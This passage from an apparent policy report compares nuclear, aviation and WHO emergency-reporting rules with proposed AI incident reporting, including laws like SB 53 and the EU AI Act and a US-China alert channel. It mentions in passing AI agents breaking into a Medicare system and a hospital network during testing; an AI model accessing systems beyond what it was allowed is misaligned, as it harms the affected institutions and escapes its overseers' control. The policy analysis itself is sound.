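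Scientists outside the IAEA had more success in locating the source. IRSN compared weather simulations with 368 measurements from 28 countries and concluded that the release most likely occurred between the Volga and the Urals in the last week of September. Germany's radiation-protection office also considered the southern Urals a highly probable source. An IRSN official quoted by the news agency NucNet thought the release could have come from Russia or Kazakhstan. In November, Russia's weather service, Roshydromet, drew attention to its measurements from 25 September. Two monitoring posts within 100 kilometres of Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses spent nuclear fuel, had recorded 986 and 440 times the previous month's level.

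Mayak and its owner, the state company Rosatom, denied any involvement. Mayak said it had not made ruthenium-106 sources or separated the metal from spent fuel for years. Roshydromet pointed out that levels in Romania had been higher than in Russia, which on its face is evidence against a Russian source.

Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019) gave the fullest scientific answer to the denials in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, which draws on 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of fallout. The team ruled out a satellite burning up in the atmosphere and, despite high readings there, a release in Romania. The data suggested a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, "possibly" Mayak. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) links the release to a failed attempt to make a radioactive source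 for a physics experiment. In *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020) found that stable forms of ruthenium in air filters were consistent with civilian nuclear work. The evidence for the region is strong because different methods agree on it, but the evidence for Mayak itself is weaker because no outsider has taken measurements at the site.

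European regulators tried to close that gap. A Russian institute set up an international scientific commission, which met in January and April 2018 but reached no joint conclusion about the source. *2017: Release of Ruthenium-106*, a statement by the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), records that the group officially asked the Russian regulator about taking measurements on site and did not get a positive answer. ENSREG had no further option under the convention, because no article provides for visits without the host's consent. Even an admission by Russia might not have proved a breach, because the cloud was harmless by the time it reached other countries. Russia could have argued that the release had no "radiological safety significance" abroad and that it therefore had no duty to report it.

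### What would carry over to AI

Contact points are the easiest part of the nuclear reporting system to copy. A staffed line between developers, governments and an international body would cost little. It would have spared Australia the delay while OpenAI's email about the Medicare break-in sat unread, though not the much longer delay before OpenAI sent it.

A rule like Article 5, which requires a state to send whatever data it has, would have helped more. OpenAI would have had to send its first findings once it had recorded the breach, and correct them later. The drawback is that early messages will contain mistakes. Japan's first message left out the plant that mattered most, and OpenAI's first email was wrong about the credentials. Officials would have to treat a first notice as a reason to investigate further, and be slower to order drastic measures based on it.

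Parts of the Assistance Convention would also fit AI. A country whose water utilities are under attack by AI agents could ask for outside experts, keep command of the operation and promise them immunity. The treaty already covers private people and companies acting on a helping state's behalf, which matters because much of the expertise on a frontier model is inside the company that built it. But that company might also have caused the emergency. A promise not to sue over damage done during the response could then protect it from claims about the original accident, since investigators may struggle to tell harm done by the model from harm done by an attempt to stop it.

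The nuclear rules' treatment of weapons would be harder to apply to AI. Reactors and warheads are separate objects, so negotiators could make reporting voluntary for warhead accidents and still cover every civilian power plant. But armed forces and civilian customers can use the same AI model, so a state that wanted to keep an incident quiet could call the model military.

Nuclear regulators also know which sites to watch. The world has a little over 400 working power reactors, each with a licence and a fixed address, so the IAEA could name the Japanese plants at risk within an hour. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so the comparison works fairly well while a model is in training or internal testing. It stops working once someone publishes or steals the weights. The convention requires a state to give the accident's "exact location", and weather centres can forecast where a plume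 will go. But a model with copies on rented servers in four countries has no single location, and no one has a comparable forecast of its spread.

The largest difference is that other countries can measure radiation from outside. Swedish instruments detected the release from Chernobyl, so the Soviet Union could not hide it. Since then, every government has known that a neighbour's filters will probably pick up a large release within days, which gives it a reason to report the accident first, whatever the treaty requires. An AI attack also leaves traces that its victims can find, as Hugging Face did, but like the scientists of 2017 they may not learn who was responsible. A new capability on a developer's servers leaves no trace abroad. Unless outsiders such as AI security institutes can test the model there, other governments will know about the capability only if the company or its government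 tells them.

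## Who would report an AI emergency, and why they might not

An alert about an AI emergency must pass through several people before it reaches a foreign government, and any of them can delay it. Suppose an engineer at a Californian developer notices on a Friday night that an agent in testing has logged in to a hospital network in Brazil. The engineer may mistake the traffic for a glitch, or may report it to a colleague on call who sees no need to stop the test, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

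If the staff on call do take the alert seriously, it goes up to managers, security chiefs and lawyers, who have understandable reasons to wait. The first facts are usually incomplete, a mistaken report is embarrassing, and a correct one may bring lawsuits or delay a product. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in 29 days after recording it.

The company's report then goes to a public agency, which may have nobody on duty who can judge it and probably has no say in foreign affairs. Diplomats or intelligence officials would have to decide whether to warn Brazil, and they might prefer to keep quiet about what an American model can do. Even a warning sent abroad can sit unread, as OpenAI's email to Australia did. Writing directly to the affected agency can be faster than going through governments, but it leaves the company to decide whom to tell, when, and in what words.

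### What the laws require

Four sets of rules now govern the step from company to government, although one of them takes effect only in January 2027.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
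| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | The same | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

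SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, normally every three months. This requirement is the part of the act most likely to reveal a dangerous capability before an accident, but a quarterly summary is too slow for a capability that appears suddenly.

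Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (broadly the most capable ones), sets no deadline in days for reporting a serious incident. The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Article 55 still binds companies that have not signed.

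All of these deadlines are shorter than OpenAI's 29 days. If they had run from 12 August, by which time the company had recorded the break-in, New York's deadline would have fallen on 15 August, the code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach on 17 August, and California's on 27 August.

The comparison makes the laws look stronger than they are, however. A break-in that hurt nobody may fall below their harm thresholds. The AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and developers could argue about how far that exclusion covers an accident during training. When each deadline starts also matters. OpenAI said it delayed because it needed to validate the facts, and a deadline that runs from when a company "determines" that an incident occurred puts little pressure on a company that is still investigating.

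None of the four would have sent a warning to Australia. SB 53 lets Californian officials pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. It does not list foreign governments, so Washington would have to decide whether to tell them. The New York office is also a state body. Reports to Brussels can reach several EU governments, and Article 78 of the AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. Officials can call their foreign counterparts, and the AI security institutes already know one another, but a developer could meet every deadline in the table without any warning reaching the country under attack.

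### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The nearest thing to an alert system between governments is a channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. The idea grew out of broader talks. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026), China confirmed in May, around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing, that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, and both feared misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs.

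Just after meeting China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 September that Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism". Bessent wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). The proposal was narrower than that aim. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the mechanism would cover national security incidents and that US export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks.

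Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to the channel during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. The White House announced it on 25 September, and Beijing made no immediate comment, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua confirmed the agreement the next day in *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

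China's announcement referred to AI, but the White House's referred to "SI incidents" because Trump wants officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The difference is probably only in wording. Trump objects that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and he has not suggested that the new term covers fewer systems. Negotiators who have to define an incident should still agree on which systems they mean.

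Bessent gave a little more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He described a direct channel for each side to alert the other to serious incidents, and he expected the two to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not mention testing.

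Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. The meeting took place amid new American restrictions on AI chips, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The most specific result that either side reported came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Xinhua's account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

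Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump himself spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes". None of these remarks described a working alert channel. Trump and Xi are next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce there. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, so AI may get little of their time.

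Neither government has published a definition of an incident. One investor, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI system or a market crash. The experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, gave different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's definition would have covered all four of the 2026 incidents had the victims been Chinese, while Chan's would probably have covered none of them.

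The public documents do not name the people at either end of the channel, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out two days before the Shenzhen meeting. Triolo expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, wants alerts involving nuclear command systems to go quickly to the two leaders. These roles differ because a specialist can explain a log file but cannot promise that a country will not retaliate.

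The governments have not set a deadline either, so Bessent's promise of a swift warning could mean an hour or a month. They also have not said what the recipient should do after receiving it.

Perhaps the largest gap is in what companies must tell their own governments. Governments can't share warnings they never receive, so Triolo argues that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their main developers to report. China partly does this already. Since November 2025, its internet regulator has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour, and most other network operators to do so within four. But those rules cover damage to networks, and a model that shows an alarming new skill in a laboratory may not have damaged anything.

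Governments may also leave an existing channel unused. In February 2023, after American forces had shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart and Beijing declined. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at an event covered by VOA that the modest September agreement may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Even the channel's sponsors are deeply suspicious. According to Frudd, Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". Yet the developers in all four of the 2026 incidents were American. Chinese officials alerted to one of these incidents would have had to accept that an American company had caused it by accident, which would be hard for a rival that hears such statements.

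### Why silence can pay

Someone who reports an incident bears a fairly certain cost now. A company may lose customers, face lawsuits or have to postpone a release, and a government may reveal a weakness or invite restrictions on its exports. Most of the benefit goes to other people, who get time to protect themselves. If the reporter considers only its own interests, it will report when

c < pF + h.

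Here c is what a company loses by reporting, p is the chance that someone else discovers the incident, F is the penalty for having kept silent, and h is the value of any help the company receives. The penalty includes lost trust as well as fines. The condition leaves out the benefit to everyone else, so a company may still lose by sending a warning that would save other countries billions.

The size of a fine can determine whether reporting makes financial sense. Suppose a report would cost a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion about $50 million in delays and legal fees, leaving aside any help it might receive and any effect on its reputation. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, too little to change the decision even if discovery were certain. The EU's maximum would be 3% of revenue, or $600 million, so the developer should report if it thinks the chance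 of discovery is above 50/600, or about 8%. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the true threshold would be higher. Fear of a scandal probably matters more to many companies than either fine.

The same condition for reporting applies at each step. An engineer who goes over a manager's head risks losing a job and perhaps valuable shares, and gains little if the alarm proves right. For a government, the chance that an unreported event is discovered may be large for a break-in but tiny for a new capability, which leaves no trace abroad. A foreign court is unlikely to fine a government for failing to report either.

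South Africa faced travel bans in 2021 after promptly reporting a new coronavirus variant. It notified the WHO on 24 November, and the WHO named the variant Omicron two days later. By then Britain had stopped flights from six southern African countries. The EU and the United States announced restrictions on 26 November, and the American ban covered eight countries, several of which had not reported any cases. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishment for the country's skill in genetic sequencing. The bans also delayed deliveries of chemicals that its laboratories needed to track the variant, so reporting it had, if anything, hindered South Africa's response.

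Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, taken before South Africa reported the variant. It had been spreading in countries that faced no travel ban because they had not yet detected it. The United States lifted its travel restrictions on 31 December, when Omicron was already causing most American infections.

In terms of narrow self-interest, South Africa might have done better to wait. It reported anyway, which suggests that the condition leaves out other reasons to report. Scientists wanted to share what they had found, and the government had a legal duty to report it. Nobody knows how many other governments concluded from South Africa's experience that they should wait. The same could happen with AI if a country announced that its leading developer had found a dangerous flaw. Its trading partners could block that developer's products, while rival models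 with the same flaw stayed on sale because nobody had tested them.

### Making it cheaper to report

Aviation has gone furthest in lowering c. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the rules for investigating accidents in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention of 1944. The country where an accident happens must notify, with minimum delay, the countries that registered, operate, designed and built the aircraft. It then leads the investigation, and each of those countries may send a representative. The sole purpose is to prevent further accidents, and Annex 13 expressly rules out apportioning blame. Investigators must protect witness statements and cockpit recordings from other uses unless an authority finds that disclosure matters more. They should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if they can, a final one within a year.

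Under an AI version of Annex 13, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare break-in. The United States would have sent a representative as the country where the model was built, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers. Australian officials would have had a right to the evidence, instead of depending on emails that turned out to contain an error.

The aviation model has limits. A no-blame investigation does not stop prosecutors or claimants from starting their own cases, so a developer's lawyers may still advise silence. Airliners carry flight recorders that meet an international standard, while an AI developer decides which logs to keep and holds them itself. The country leading the investigation may also be responsible for the disaster. Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. Iran denied it for three days, and Annex 13 left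 Iran to lead the investigation.

Confidentiality works best for near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the report, and the aviation regulator waives most penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Pilots, mechanics and controllers have filed more than two million reports. Anonymity would be harder to protect in frontier AI because there are so few developers that a reader could often guess which company had written a report. SB 53 offers weaker protection by exempting incident reports from California's public records law, which shields a company from journalists and competitors but not from the state.

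Whistleblower protection helps when the company itself blocks the alert. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. It does not cover reports to foreign governments, so an engineer who warned the Australian authorities directly could not rely on it. The law also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting line. The EU extends its general whistleblower rules to breaches of the AI Act. None of these measures help if nobody has noticed a break-in.

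Reports from third parties make an emergency more likely to become known even if the government concerned stays silent. Cloud companies see unusual traffic, security firms share suppliers and customers, and victims keep logs. The WHO may act on information from sources other than governments and ask the country concerned to confirm it, and an AI body could have the same right. A government that expects the news to come out anyway has a reason to report it first. Third-party reports would help little with most capability shocks, because outsiders cannot see them.

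Penalties for silence affect the decision to report most directly when they fall on individuals. Hackers stole data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016, and the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 while Uber kept the theft from regulators. The public heard about it a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted him of obstruction and of concealing a crime, which his colleagues in the industry certainly noticed. But if lawmakers punish the incident as heavily as the cover-up, such penalties can discourage reporting as well as silence. A sensible rule would punish concealment severely and treat a prompt report as a reason for leniency.

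No one can fine a government for failing to report an emergency. Other states could instead encourage reporting by offering outside experts, early access to fixes, or a promise not to restrict the reporting country's products without evidence that the restriction would work. The travel bans that followed South Africa's report of the Omicron variant suggest that governments under pressure at home would find this last promise hard to keep.

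### Secrets and rivals

Officials in Washington and Beijing have a serious objection to reporting an emergency, because an alert gives a competitor useful information. It could reveal how a developer trains its models, which defences failed or how an intruder might repeat the attack. Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China, and Bessent insists that the United States must stay ahead. Triolo believes that how long the US-China channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

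The objection is weak for an incident that has already crossed a border, because the victim has its own logs and can see much of what the agent did. An early warning needs to include only the time, the systems affected, how to block the activity, whether it is still going on and whom to call. It can leave out the model's weights, its training methods and the full record of its behaviour. According to EconoTimes, Chan likewise suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

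A new capability is a harder case, because the secret is that it exists. If a developer learns that its model can break into almost any phone, warning every government would tell some of them that such a tool is possible and encourage them to build or steal one. It could also expose flaws that phone makers have not yet fixed. Security researchers face this problem on a small scale, and they usually warn the manufacturer privately and allow it about 90 days before they publish. Governments could similarly warn the manufacturers and a few trusted AI security institutes first, then other states once a fix is ready. Until then, countries outside that group would be relying on people they did not choose, and the United States and China would probably exclude each other from any group they formed.

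Secrecy is also dangerous between armed, suspicious rivals. According to The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A short message admitting that the agents came from an American company, which was shutting them down, would reveal very little and might prevent a reprisal. But a government that had launched the attack on purpose could send the same message. The recipient would want to see the logs before believing it, which the sender would be least willing to share.

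## How the WHO declares a global health emergency

The nuclear conventions require states to warn each other of an accident, but they give nobody the power to declare an emergency. For infectious disease, the Director-General of the WHO has had that power since 2007, and has declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) nine times. At least one declaration came much too late, another went against the advice of most of the experts consulted, and a third has stayed in force for more than 12 years.

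### SARS and the travel warnings of 2003

In November 2002 a severe new pneumonia, later named SARS, began to spread in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong. The Chinese government gave the WHO no figures until 11 February 2003, when it reported 305 cases and five deaths in reply to an enquiry. The delay broke no international rule. The International Health Regulations then in force, adopted in 1969 and amended twice since, covered only cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a summary by PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. The WHO's members had called for a broader version in 1995 but had not finished it.

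The WHO still issued a global alert about SARS on 12 March 2003, and on 2 April it advised travellers to postpone all but essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, its strictest travel warning up to then. Three weeks later it added Beijing, Shanxi and Toronto. No rule set out what evidence such a warning needed or how a city could contest it. Canadian officials protested, and the WHO withdrew the warning for Toronto within a week. The outbreak was over by July, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths.

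Governments learned from SARS that a fast WHO warning could help stop an epidemic. It could also keep visitors away from a city, yet there was no agreed procedure for issuing one. The International Health Regulations (2005), which took effect in June 2007, addressed both points by giving the WHO the power to declare an emergency and specifying whom it must consult, what it must consider and how long its advice could last.

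### What a government must report

Under Article 4 of the WHO's current *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), each state names an office that the WHO can reach at all hours. Officials use Annex 2 to decide which events to report.

Four diseases need no further thought. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, and Ebola and similar haemorrhagic fevers, officials must put every event through four questions. They must do the same with any other event that might matter abroad, including an outbreak of unknown cause. The questions are:

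1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The government must notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of the four yes-or-no questions is yes. This threshold is low, since 11 of the 16 possible sets of answers contain at least two yeses. A low threshold is acceptable because a notification commits the WHO only to looking into the event.

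Annex 1 requires national officials to be able to assess an urgent report within 48 hours, and Article 6 gives them 24 hours after the assessment to notify the WHO. A government that uses all the time allowed therefore notifies the WHO three days after the first report reached the capital.

The Ebola outbreak of 2026 shows how the questions apply to a real case. On 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed that Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of Ebola virus, was circulating in Ituri, a north-eastern province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers there had died within four days, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa. Most of the evidence in the table comes from the WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), which describes the situation on 16 May.

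| Question | Evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious? | 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths; no approved vaccine or treatment | Yes |
| Unusual? | A rare virus; clusters of unexplained deaths; deaths among health workers | Yes |
| Likely to spread abroad? | Two apparently unconnected cases in Kampala, Uganda, both in travellers from Congo | Yes |
| Likely to bring restrictions? | Countries closed borders and stopped flights in earlier Ebola outbreaks | Yes |

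An official who wanted to play down the outbreak could have answered no to the second question, since this was Congo's 17th Ebola outbreak. The answers to the other questions would still have required notification.

### From a rumour to a declaration

A government might not report an outbreak, as the WHO learned from SARS. Article 9 therefore lets the WHO use other sources, such as news reports, doctors and laboratories, and keep a source's name confidential where it has good reason. Before acting on such a report, the WHO must try to verify it with the government concerned. Article 10 gives that government 24 hours to reply and share what it knows. If the government declines the WHO's offer to assess the event together, the WHO can share its information with other states when the risk is great enough.

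The WHO used this procedure at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 its staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on a Wuhan health authorities' website, and on 1 January they asked China to verify it. China supplied information on 3 January, later than Article 10 allows, and the Regulations set no penalty for the delay.

The next step is to declare a PHEIC, which Article 1 defines as an extraordinary event that poses a risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Under Article 12, a Director-General who believes a PHEIC is occurring must consult the country where the event is happening. If the two agree, the Director-General can declare the emergency and then ask an Emergency Committee what states should do. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General also asks the committee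 whether the event is an emergency, so the country cannot veto a declaration.

The Director-General picks the committee's members from a standing roster of outside experts. Under Article 48, at least one member should be a nominee of the affected country. The committee meets in private and only advises, and the Director-General makes the final decision under Article 49.

In the first eight emergencies, the committee met before the declaration. In 2026, Congo and Uganda had been open about the risk, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency without waiting for the committee. He did so on 17 May, two days after the laboratory result, though the WHO's African office dates the decision to 16 May. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with him, according to the WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

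A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations, which states do not have to follow. Those issued on 22 May 2026 divided countries into three groups. The WHO advised Congo and Uganda to screen departing travellers, monitor each patient's contacts for 21 days and report cases to it daily. It advised their neighbours to prepare laboratories and response teams and to investigate suspicious deaths within 24 hours. It advised other countries mainly to inform travellers and be ready to handle anyone who arrived sick. The WHO did not recommend that any country stop flights or refuse entry to travellers from the affected area.

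Under Article 15, these recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Article 43 lets states adopt stricter measures, but a state that seriously disrupts international travel must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours.

### The nine emergencies

The WHO made no new declaration in 2025 and one in 2026.

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Length | Main dispute |
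|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 16 months | Whether the WHO overreacted to a mostly mild virus, on advice from experts with industry ties |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Open; extended in August 2026 | Over 12 years | Whether a long eradication campaign is an emergency |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 20 months | Months of delay |
| Zika and related birth defects | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 10 months | Whether the WHO ended it too early |
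| Ebola, Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 months | Three earlier decisions not to declare |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 39 months | A week's delay after the committee split |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 10 months | A declaration without the committee's agreement |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 13 months | A separate African declaration a day earlier |
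| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Open; extended in November 2026 | Over 6 months | Why a fast declaration has not contained the outbreak |

The WHO must review its emergency recommendations because they expire after three months, but no emergency has ended in less than nine months.

The WHO announced the West African Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014 and declared an international emergency 138 days later. By then countries had reported more than 1,700 cases and 932 deaths. Internal emails that the Associated Press obtained in 2015 show that senior WHO officials discussed a declaration in early June. They worried that it would anger the affected governments and damage those countries' economies, and some saw it as a last resort.

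The timing also added to suspicion that the WHO responds faster when rich countries feel threatened. In the three weeks before the declaration, the virus reached Nigeria by plane and two infected American aid workers flew home for treatment. These events were also evidence of international spread, one of the legal criteria, so the timing alone doesn't prove why the WHO acted when it did. But the virus had spread from Guinea to Liberia months earlier, when the same criterion could already have applied.

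The delay over COVID-19 was much shorter. The committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split roughly in half. The WHO knew of 584 cases, nine of them outside China, and Tedros decided to wait. On 30 January, with 7,794 known cases in 19 countries, the committee agreed that there was an emergency and he declared it. The number of known cases had grown 13-fold in a week, which means that it doubled about every

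7 / log₂(7,794/584) ≈ 1.9 days.

Much of this increase came from laboratories working through a backlog of tests, so the virus was spreading more slowly than the figures rose. Even so, if a committee asks for another week in such conditions, the outbreak may be very different when it meets again.

That week probably did less harm than the month that followed. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, concluded in 2021 that the WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. It also called February 2020 a "lost month", because most governments waited to see what would happen. Many took strong measures only in March, around the time Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic, a term that had no legal effect under the Regulations at the time.

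In 2022 Director-General Tedros declared mpox an emergency without the committee's support. Most members had advised against a declaration in June, and at the second meeting, in July, nine were against and six in favour. Those against pointed to the small number of deaths and feared that a declaration would stigmatise gay and bisexual men, among whom most cases had occurred. Those in favour saw a chance to stop a virus that was spreading in dozens of countries where it had not circulated before. Tedros made the declaration on 23 July, when there were about 16,000 cases in 75 countries. Cases later fell sharply, though vaccination and changes in behaviour make it hard to tell how much the declaration contributed.

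Polio raises the opposite problem, an emergency that does not end. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status* records that the polio committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026. In August it unanimously advised continuing the emergency, although Pakistan and Afghanistan, the only countries where wild polio is still endemic, had reported just four wild cases between them that year. But according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026), 57 environmental samples in Pakistan had tested positive, and insecurity had kept vaccinators from about 250,000 children in one region. The emergency also gives the WHO grounds to ask that travellers from affected countries carry proof of vaccination.

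The drawback is that "emergency" has come to describe a normal state of affairs. Under Article 15, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, which for polio was in May 2015. The WHO has kept renewing its polio recommendations anyway, so a sunset clause in a treaty does not guarantee that an emergency measure will end.

### Do the committees follow their own criteria?

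In *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025), Hemmat and colleagues examined all 101 statements that ten Emergency Committees issued between April 2009 and November 2023. Seven of the committees dealt with events that became official emergencies. One researcher coded each statement by hand, and the team then agreed on the common themes.

The committees gave very different weight to similar facts. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease that emerged in the Middle East, advised against a declaration partly because the virus was not yet spreading steadily between people. The committee on the new coronavirus had evidence of human-to-human transmission at its first meeting and still did not advise a declaration. The Zika committee treated gaps in knowledge as a reason to declare an emergency. During the Congo Ebola outbreak of 2018–20, the committee accepted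 in one statement that the event was extraordinary and that cases in Uganda were international spread, but argued that formal recommendations would not improve the response.

A month later, the same Ebola committee changed its mind after a case in Goma, a Congolese city of two million near the Rwandan border. It also hoped that a declaration would make the world "take notice and redouble our efforts". Attracting attention may be a declaration's most useful effect, but it is not one of the legal criteria for making one.

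Hemmat and colleagues found some improvement. The average statement grew from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards, and the 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria explicitly. But the committee did not go through the criteria in the same way when it considered ending that emergency.

An earlier analysis of 66 statements also found vague and inconsistent reasoning. The two studies share many of the same statements, so they are only partly independent. Both rely on what the committees published, which may leave out arguments that members made in private. Some inconsistency is to be expected because diseases differ. The findings support the narrower complaint that governments could not use past decisions to predict the next one.

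In January 2020 the coronavirus committee also objected to the "restrictive and binary nature" of the decision, since the Regulations offered no level between an emergency and no emergency. An intermediate level might have let the members who wanted more evidence agree to a warning that week, but it might also have become an easy way to avoid declaring an emergency.

### What a declaration changes

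A declaration has little effect if national authorities do not act on it. *A legal mapping of 48 WHO member states* (2024), a study in the Lancet, searched national emergency laws for the terms "PHEIC" and "pandemic". Only 16% of the countries had laws that mentioned a PHEIC, while 37.5% had laws that mentioned a pandemic. The abstract gives the sample as 28 states, but the title's 48 is almost certainly right, because 37.5% of 48 is exactly 18 and 37.5% of 28 is not a whole number.

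In most of these countries, a PHEIC does not automatically trigger any domestic powers. Even a law that mentions a PHEIC may leave the decision to the cabinet. The declaration may still influence governments, since a health minister can respond to it by using general emergency powers. The study examined the wording of laws, and according to its abstract, nobody has shown whether the word "pandemic" influenced governments more than the January 2020 declaration did.

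The WHO declared an emergency over the current Ebola outbreak within two days of the laboratory result, yet by 17 November Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to the WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* reports that infections and deaths rose at roughly twice the rate seen in the first six months of the West African epidemic. Attacks on health workers have disrupted the response, and some staff have reportedly gone unpaid since August.

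A slower declaration would hardly have helped, and the two epidemics differ in important ways. There were already 246 suspected cases when the WHO raised the alarm, so much of the damage was done before the procedure began. The longest part of OpenAI's delay over the Medicare break-in also came before anyone at the company had noticed the break-in. The WHO's powers to declare an emergency and give advice do not cover finding an outbreak early, securing roads or paying nurses. In its latest advice, published on 27 November, the WHO again called for better security and faster research (WHO, 2026).

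### A higher alarm and an unfinished treaty

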